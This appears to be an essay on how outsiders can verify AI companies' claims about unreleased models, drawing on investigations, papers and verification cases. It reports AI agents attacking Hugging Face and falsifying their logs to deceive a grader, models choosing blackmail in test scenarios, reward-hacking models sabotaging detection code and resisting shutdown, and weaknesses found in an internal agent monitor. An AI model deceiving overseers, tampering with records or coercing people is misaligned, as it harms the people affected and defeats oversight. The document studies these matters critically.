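In about 7% of the transcripts (at least 96), the agent falsified part of the record, so that the log showed a different action from the one it had taken. According to the agents' reasoning, they hoped to deceive the automated grader, and the investigators found no case where an agent aimed to deceive people. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot.

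An evaluator can't count the falsifications that succeeded perfectly, and the team's automated search missed some falsifications that the team later found by other means. METR reasonably argued that the agents were far from able to hide large-scale tampering, and that if they had become able to, some partly successful attempts should have turned up first. The agents also had to make preparations that showed in their transcripts, and they seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, where they discussed their plans openly.

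The falsified records should only slightly lower a reader's confidence in the main facts of the attack. The investigators could match messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Hugging Face, which has no reason to protect OpenAI, also published its own timeline, and its date for shutting the agents out agrees with the transcripts. The claim that no agent deleted messages from the board is weaker, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained enough control over the system holding it to delete messages fairly easily.

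### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which was too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, some only after a while, and expected that others remained.

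Using Sol also meant asking a model to report on an attack that other copies of it had taken part in. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have made the incident sound too concerning. The investigators concluded that Sol tends to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it is reading about. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

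The investigators suspected Sol of being too charitable about the agents' deception and of exaggerating how impressive and well organised they were. The published account may therefore understate the deception, and its claims about coordination deserve more caution. In one check on those claims, nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work passed down from a single coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. Even 15% would be a lot of delegation, but Sol probably did much of the tracing, so the same bias could affect this result.

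A model from another company would have been more likely to make different mistakes, so agreement between the two models would have been stronger evidence. But OpenAI might well have refused to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor's servers. The investigators would have examined far less of the evidence without AI analysis, and METR considered a similar investigation completely infeasible without it.

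### Thirty quotations

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased the rest in curly brackets.

Verbatim excerpts let readers decide for themselves whether an agent really understood that it was doing something forbidden or was only musing about it, which can depend on one or two words. A paraphrase gives them somebody else's decision. In this case Sol had often found the passage too, so a reader of a paraphrase is two steps away from what the agent wrote. However, neither thirty excerpts nor a hundred could show how common a motive was among 1,200 agents.

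OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, METR again noted that it relies on good relationships with companies, and added that the investigators knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admitted that this had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims.

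The defence is persuasive about the report's facts but less so about its emphasis. OpenAI can't have wanted a published account of 700 agents attacking another company, and the report lists the weaknesses of its own evidence at length. But two reports can contain the same true statements and leave readers with quite different impressions of how badly a company behaved, and the authors say they did not make their choices with only accuracy in mind. Readers should therefore trust the counts and the sequence of events more than the report's generally warm tone towards OpenAI.

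### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second investigation, at Anthropic, examined how scores had changed over time, and it had much more time than the first. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models or get the chance to. This mattered less than at OpenAI because METR was studying a trend.

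METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team held this view.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The comparison is a ratio of two growth rates:

acceleration = yearly growth in score since October 2025 / yearly growth from March 2024 to October 2025

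METR's main estimate of this ratio was 1.9, so a year now brings nearly as much progress on the index as two years did before. Other methods gave quite different estimates.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using redacted evidence too | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

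The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but METR said only that values in that range would not surprise it.

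The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's real progress before October 2025 was a quarter faster than the index shows, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Outsiders could not have reached METR's estimate from public models alone. Mowshowitz argues that the public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the internal models rule this out. According to Brinsa, METR was more cautious and found that newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. METR dated each of these models by when it became available to most Anthropic employees. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also stressed that the acceleration is visible only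 if the internal models are included. This is a rare case where access to unreleased models, or at least to their scores, changed the answer to a question that outsiders were already trying to answer.

METR was less sure of the cause. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated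 this as very loose evidence. It also isn't comparable with the other figures, because a researcher who writes code in minutes may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. The summary line of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, but omits the caveats about well-specified tasks and the margin of error, which Anthropic had included.

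METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate.

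### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as the company's view that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR also read the private version, and Brinsa compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the numbers in this version and found that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

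The public wording fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt. Suppose the company put the chance that it had passed two at 40%. "Not yet" would still have been the likelier answer, but a reader who took it as settled would have had a 40% chance of being wrong. Grossman's apple buyers would have done better, because they would have assumed the least favourable number the wording allowed, just under two. For once, extreme scepticism would have brought a reader very close to the private figure.

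The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's November findings as showing that the company had already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, so her view is an informed reading of the public evidence only.

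METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A reader of the August report would have had little reason to suspect this and had to wait almost three months to find out.

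However, the November estimate doesn't prove that the August statement was false. In August Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what the speed would be without AI. METR compared progress on benchmarks with progress in an earlier period, and some of the increase had causes other than AI. The policy's threshold uses a third baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI's help mattered. All three ratios can be near two at once even though they measure different things.

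### How to read a redaction statement

METR puts a short statement about redactions at the top of these reports. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Readers can learn a lot from these statements if they notice how the wording varies.

METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the Frontier Risk Report's conclusions, except where the text noted it. The statement on the Hugging Face investigation is almost identical. If these statements are accurate, the published evidence and the marked redactions together are roughly what persuaded the authors. Readers have to take METR's word only that nothing else important was redacted, and they can examine the published evidence and disagree with the conclusions.

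The November statement gives them no such opportunity. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but readers can't see most of what it relied on. They have METR's judgment and some benchmark results, but the results alone would support only a much vaguer conclusion. METR did describe all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, in a table or at the relevant place in the text, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

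An invented example shows how much redaction can weaken a reader's conclusion. Suppose METR and a reader both start at even odds on whether progress has roughly doubled. The public evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour, and the redacted evidence, which we can treat as independent, has a ratio of 5. METR's odds become 15 to 1, or 94%. If the reader gives no weight to the redacted evidence, they reach only 75%. But the reader can also take into account METR's description of that evidence. If METR would describe it as supportive 80% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it's false, a supportive description has a ratio of about 2.7, and the reader reaches 89%.

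A reader who trusts METR loses only a little confidence, but the bigger problem is that nobody else can find METR's mistakes. METR caught Anthropic's mistake about pressure on the chain of thought by asking for details, but an outside statistician who suspects that METR misread an estimate of algorithmic progress has nothing to examine. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

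METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it may publish, and he may be right. But a company's decision to keep something secret shows that it is valuable to competitors, not that it points to faster progress.

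Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by arguing that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. This is a strong reason to withhold measurements that reveal which methods work, but a weaker reason to withhold forecasts, which probably reveal more about how fast Anthropic expects to move than about how it will do so. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. It also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its silence on whether the redactions were justified shouldn't count as approval.

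Another limit of a redaction statement is that it covers only material the evaluator saw. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. METR disclosed the change anyway, but an evaluator with weaker rights, or less willing to use them, might not have.

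A report with no redactions can still show readers very little. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which deals with Anthropic's February report, notes that Anthropic did not ask for comment on specific redactions. But the company's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out of the report.

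### Embedded evaluators

While METR was finishing its assessment, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). The company said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic linked the plan to a commitment it had made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

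*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-member METR team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and has company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

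Under these terms, unlike those of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, a team that decides a model is dangerous can say so, but it may not be able to say why. For the November assessment, for example, published three weeks after the announcement, METR was free to share its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them.

Employee-like access should also improve on what the Hugging Face investigators had. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what to ask for, and they spent their first two visits on transcripts the company had picked. Investigators who can search for themselves are more likely to find something that nobody thought to mention.

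A team that stays at a company can also check whether the company fixes the problems the team finds. Bot Mutiny describes another exercise, in which METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found some, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

Staying inside a company can weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include relevant expertise and independence, so they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on equity more clearly than the one on dependence, because it makes heavy use of companies' models without paying. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may also come to see things as the staff do, or take jobs there. During the November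 assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is likely to happen more often as companies bring in more evaluators, and a rule about equity won't prevent it.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, commented on the arrangement to TechCrunch. EconoTimes reports that she said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team could not fully repeat the results of either 2026 investigation, because OpenAI had locked away the model behind the attack and Anthropic had withheld most of the measurements that METR found most useful.

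## What outsiders can check without the model

Outsiders can check some claims about an unreleased model without access to the model or the company's logs. A company may announce that its model produced something, such as a proof or a working attack on a cipher. It may report that the model behaves in a certain way at a certain rate, as Anthropic did with blackmail. It may describe how a result came about, including which model did the work and how much help it had. Or it may claim that the model lacks something, such as dangerous goals. One announcement often combines several of these claims, and outsiders who confirm the easiest one may start to believe the others without any better evidence for them.

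### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that programs use to sign and encrypt data. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers, called seeds, that determine these curves. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA never explained where it got the seeds, and the best available story was that an employee had scrambled a joke sentence about a pay rise. Some people suspected a backdoor.

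In October 2026 an internal Claude model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the time on a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) describes how to confirm this. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program that starts the generator at a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejects any that don't give a valid curve. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the standard curves. The program recovers nine other published seeds in the same way.

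A wrong explanation could hardly have passed this test. A 20-byte seed can take about 10⁴⁸ values. Someone who tried the first 10,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 would make about 6 × 10¹¹ attempts, so the chance of hitting even one particular seed by luck is less than 1 in 10³⁶. Anyone can run the program, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic or Valsorda. Ordinary testimony is less convincing because a company could have made up its result, but that possibility hardly matters here. The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda couldn't find out why, but this doesn't weaken the matches.

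Outsiders can check only the answer, not how it was found. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the model took under 30 minutes and that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the joke-sentence theory. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell from the seeds whether those people or the model did most of the thinking. Outsiders could give the puzzle to a public model, but the solution is now online, so they would need a model trained before October 2026. Even then, success would show only that such models can solve the puzzle, not what happened at Anthropic.

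### How OpenAI found its proof

The same gap caused a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents running on a model unavailable to the public found the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a written proof and to a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

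Anyone can check the proof in Lean, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Readers still have to trust Lean, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. But that statement is far shorter than the proof, and Lean can list any assumptions the proof relies on. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, and The Next Web suggested that a company with an unambiguous solution would have done so. Such guesses about motive add little when a computer can check the proof, though they are useful when readers have only testimony.

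OpenAI's account of how it found the proof is much harder to check. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI wrote that it heard rumours on 1 September that two prize problems had been solved, launched its agents, and had its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method.

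Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing something, but they disagree about whether it learned more than a rumour. Outsiders can compare the proofs, but the comparison is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew. Scientific American reports that the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said its model had solved the related Euler problem in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Two strong teams may well arrive at the same method independently because it is the one that works, and a team that had seen someone else's draft could still solve a related problem in its own way.

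Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI later stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair released it. Willison quotes OpenAI's further admission that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Outsiders can't settle the question because the evidence is in OpenAI's training records, and even OpenAI seems unable to trace all the data that went into its model.

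Checking the Lean file also reveals nothing about which model wrote the proof, though a company could in principle prove that cryptographically. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The proof is strong evidence that OpenAI has a system able to do such mathematics, but much weaker evidence of how far the model could have got without the rumours or the staff who directed it.

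### A discovery with no published method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). With the details, a cryptographer could check such a finding as surely as Valsorda checked the seeds, but the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had a good reason, since attackers could use the details too.

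Readers have some confirmation from a government agency. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that there had been a new and valid discovery. Whitehouse would not discuss who had made it. The companies linked it to their own findings two days later, when they wrote that the US government's announcement of 2 December had referred to those findings.

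How much Whitehouse's confirmation adds depends on whether the NCSC checked the discovery itself. The NCSC learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. If its own cryptographers then worked through the mathematics, Britain's confirmation is nearly independent of the companies and the NSA. If it accepted the American assessment, it is more like one of Goldman's followers, who would have agreed with the guru in any case. Whitehouse's reported remarks fit either possibility. The NCSC could probably have checked the attack, since checking one is usually far easier than discovering it. The companies' agreement with each other is also hard to weigh, because their statements fit equally well whether they found the same weaknesses or different ones.

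The companies have acted on the statement at some expense. Both now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away. The NCSC has not changed its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. A reader can be fairly confident that the weaknesses are real but has little basis for judging how serious they are. Readers also cannot check the companies' statement that they reported the findings promptly, because the companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery.

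Anthropic could be more open about an earlier result because releasing the code endangered nobody. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Anthropic's researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview against HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that is not yet in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company released working code, which should recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone with such a server can test the claim. Companies have more reason to hide the details of discoveries that would do more harm, so the most alarming claims of this kind will often be the hardest to check.

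A company could sometimes demonstrate an attack without revealing the method, for example by forging a signature on a message that an outsider picks. But this works only if the attack is already practical, and it would reveal which algorithm is weak.

### Running the blackmail test on public models

For a claim about behaviour, outsiders have no evidence as solid as a seed or a proof. Even if a transcript of a model threatening an engineer is authentic, readers can't learn from it how often the model does this. They can, however, run a similar test on models they have.

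The blackmail finding is the best example. A month after Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 system card, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 16 models from Anthropic and other developers in *Agentic Misalignment* and released their code. Their main scenario was a variant of the system card's, with an executive in place of the engineer. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

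This made the finding much easier to check, because a researcher who suspected Anthropic of miscounting could run the scenario on the same models. Nobody can recall the weights of DeepSeek-R1, so that part of the result will stay checkable even if companies withdraw the models they host. The finding also held across developers, which is evidence against it being a quirk of Anthropic's own training.

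The 96% does not confirm the 84% in the system card, though. The scenarios were related but used different prompts, and the two figures differ by more than chance would usually produce in 100 runs, which suggests that such rates are sensitive to the details of the setup. The agreement between models also comes from a single design. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that it closed off most of the alternatives to harmful behaviour, and testing sixteen models with it does not correct for that.

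The models' own comments are a further reason for caution. Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Realism may have made the model more likely to choose blackmail, but the model might also have chosen blackmail first and then written reasoning to suit. The figures don't establish which explanation is right.

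Publishing the test also means that descriptions of the scenario may end up in later models' training data, and that developers can train against it. A low blackmail rate in a 2026 model is therefore less informative than the same rate would have been in May 2025. To find out whether newer models still have the tendency, outsiders need to write new scenarios rather than repeat Anthropic's test.

### Reward hacking in open-weight models

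Other findings are about what training does to a model, and outsiders can't check them with access to finished models alone. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get high scores in training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

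Outsiders have neither that model nor those tasks, but they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, to test the broader idea that learning to cheat makes a model misbehave in other ways. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) did this a few months before Anthropic's paper. It trained two OpenAI models and two open-weight Qwen models to imitate over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as gaming the marking criteria for a poem. The models then cheated at new tasks. GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models, also wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

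That only partly supports the broader idea. The most striking examples came from GPT-4.1, whose weights are private. The models also learned to cheat by copying examples, whereas Anthropic's model was rewarded for cheating while it attempted real tasks. A closer reproduction would involve rewarding an open-weight model on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, and measuring its behaviour outside those tasks before and after it discovers the loopholes.

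Suppose such an experiment would succeed 50% of the time if the broader idea is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The first figure is no higher because a small model might never find the loopholes or might be too weak to scheme. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises a reader's confidence in the idea from 50% to 83%. A failure has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and lowers it from 50% only to 36%. Four independent failures would lower it to 9%, but failures by four teams using the same small model would not be independent.

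Repeating the experiment in a Qwen model would provide little evidence about the 12% figure, whether it succeeded or failed. A success would show that cheating can spread into other misbehaviour, which would make Anthropic's result plausible. It couldn't show that Anthropic had measured its own model correctly, or that the company's ordinary training produces such models. A failure might mean that the result depends on something in Anthropic's tasks or model, and probably only Anthropic could find out what.

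### Claims that something is absent

Checking that a behaviour is absent is harder still. If a tester runs a model *n* times and never sees the behaviour, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the model might still misbehave in up to 0.3% of similar situations, or 3,000 times a day if a million of them occur daily. Even that limit assumes the runs resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better because the situation looks like a test.

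Outsiders can refute a claim that a model never does something with one good counterexample. Thousands of people using a public model are in effect looking for one, which is why METR put so much weight on the weeks of public use of Opus 4.6. Outsiders will see a counterexample from an internal-only model only if its effects leave the company. Hugging Face could establish from its own systems that somebody had broken in, but it would have found nothing if the attacks had stayed inside OpenAI's network. So the lack of outside complaints about an internal model is weak evidence that it behaves well.

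The elliptic curves show what a convincing proof of absence can look like. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way the NSA might have planted a weakness, which required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Valsorda points out that if the seeds came from a clock, the agency had only about 2³⁰ choices, even if it could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That rules out the backdoor Bernstein and Lange described. The argument works because somebody could count the possibilities, but nobody knows how to count the situations in which a language model might deceive someone.

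### Checking the documents

Outsiders can always examine what a company publishes, even when they have no access to the model. By the time the Norwegian research centre Simula published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had shut down both Claude models worldwide because of a US export-control order. The analysis compares the system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google.

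Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. So a score may be uncheckable even when the model is on sale. The reviewers also objected to how the card presented some bad news. It included AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, but placed it beneath a reassuring headline. Readers can check this complaint because the headline and the finding are in the same document. The "seven times" figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% call for very different responses.

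Simula also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about test material that had leaked into its training data. Yet it rated the company above OpenAI and Google on disclosing such leaks and on comparing its models with competitors'. A company that discloses more gives reviewers more to criticise, so a long list of faults in one system card doesn't mean the model it describes is worse.

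A fixed standard makes such comparisons fairer. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately. All three authors then settled any differences and invited the companies to object. All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria. They lacked example questions, full details of how testers had tried to get the best performance out of the models, and a statement of what results would have overturned their conclusions. The authors had chosen reports with unusually good documentation, so others from that period were probably worse.

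The missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI tested o3 and o1 on virology troubleshooting in an easier format, in which each question had a single correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends and found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The analysts checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without running the model. They compared Google's scores with published scores for human experts, which Google had left out, and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. That comparison is rough because the experts had faced the harder format on at least one test.

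STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not whether the results are right. A company could meet every criterion and still have miscounted, and a vague report may describe careful work. SecureBio could correct the impression left by the o3 report only because both models were public. With an internal-only model, a reviewer could have pointed out the easier format but not measured how much it mattered.

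### Questions to ask of a finding

- What would have to be wrong for the claim to be false: a file that anyone can test, a count, a story about how something happened, or an assurance that nothing did?
- If somebody outside the company has confirmed it, did they redo the work or read a description of it, and could they have announced that it was wrong?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, how many runs did they do, and what else did they try before this scenario?
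- Has anyone run the same test on a public model, or retested the released successor?
- If a reproduction failed, was the substitute model capable enough to show the behaviour at all?
- Did the company specify beforehand what result would have changed its mind?
- Do the numbers in the body of the document support its headline?

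## Ways companies could let others verify their claims

Outsiders cannot rerun a test on an internal-only model unless its developer helps. The developer could give a second team of testers access to the model or open its records to auditors. Cryptographers have also built tools that would let a sceptic confirm some facts about a model without seeing it, though most of these are still prototypes.

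### Keeping the tested snapshot

After an alarming test, a developer could keep the tested version of the model, with the exact prompts, settings and surrounding software, and let a second evaluator repeat the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that independent replication needs stable access to one version of a model, even after newer versions replace it. They add that this prevents developers from reporting only their best runs. That last claim seems too strong, because the second team may hear only about the tests it gets to repeat.

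The second team should compare rates, not exact words. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's arithmetic varies slightly with the software and with how the computer groups requests, and that one changed word alters everything after it. Rates are enough for most purposes. If the second team ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario 100 times on the same version of Opus 4, and the true rate was 84%, its result would fall between about 77% and 91% in 95% of such tests. A result of 50% would mean that Anthropic had miscounted or the team had not reproduced the setup.

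Storing an old model costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. It costs more to maintain software that can still run the model, protect another copy of the weights from theft and provide staff to help outside researchers. OpenAI evidently keeps some snapshots, since Højmark and colleagues could retrain copies of four from o3's training. It also encrypted the model behind the Hugging Face attack and did not announce that it had deleted it, so a supervised rerun may still be possible. Companies already lend snapshots to evaluators they choose, but they could go further by making a standing offer to let a team with no ties to the company repeat a published test.

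### How much access an evaluator gets

A second evaluator with only a few days and a chat window can repeat a simple test but not much else. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that a company can grant, each combining use of the model, information about it, and time.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and raw chains of thought, including from snapshots and helpful-only variants | Mostly outlines, such as topics left out of the training data and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
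| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also read and alter the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so an evaluation may fall short of AL1 for lack of time, even if the company is generous in other ways.

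Each level of access lets outsiders check different claims. To find out how often a model gives a certain one-word answer, an evaluator with AL1 access has to ask many times and count, while one with AL2 access can read the probability directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it mattered that ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4. Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 came from the model's internal activity, so an outsider would need something like AL3 access to check them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted this kind of access on a closed model.

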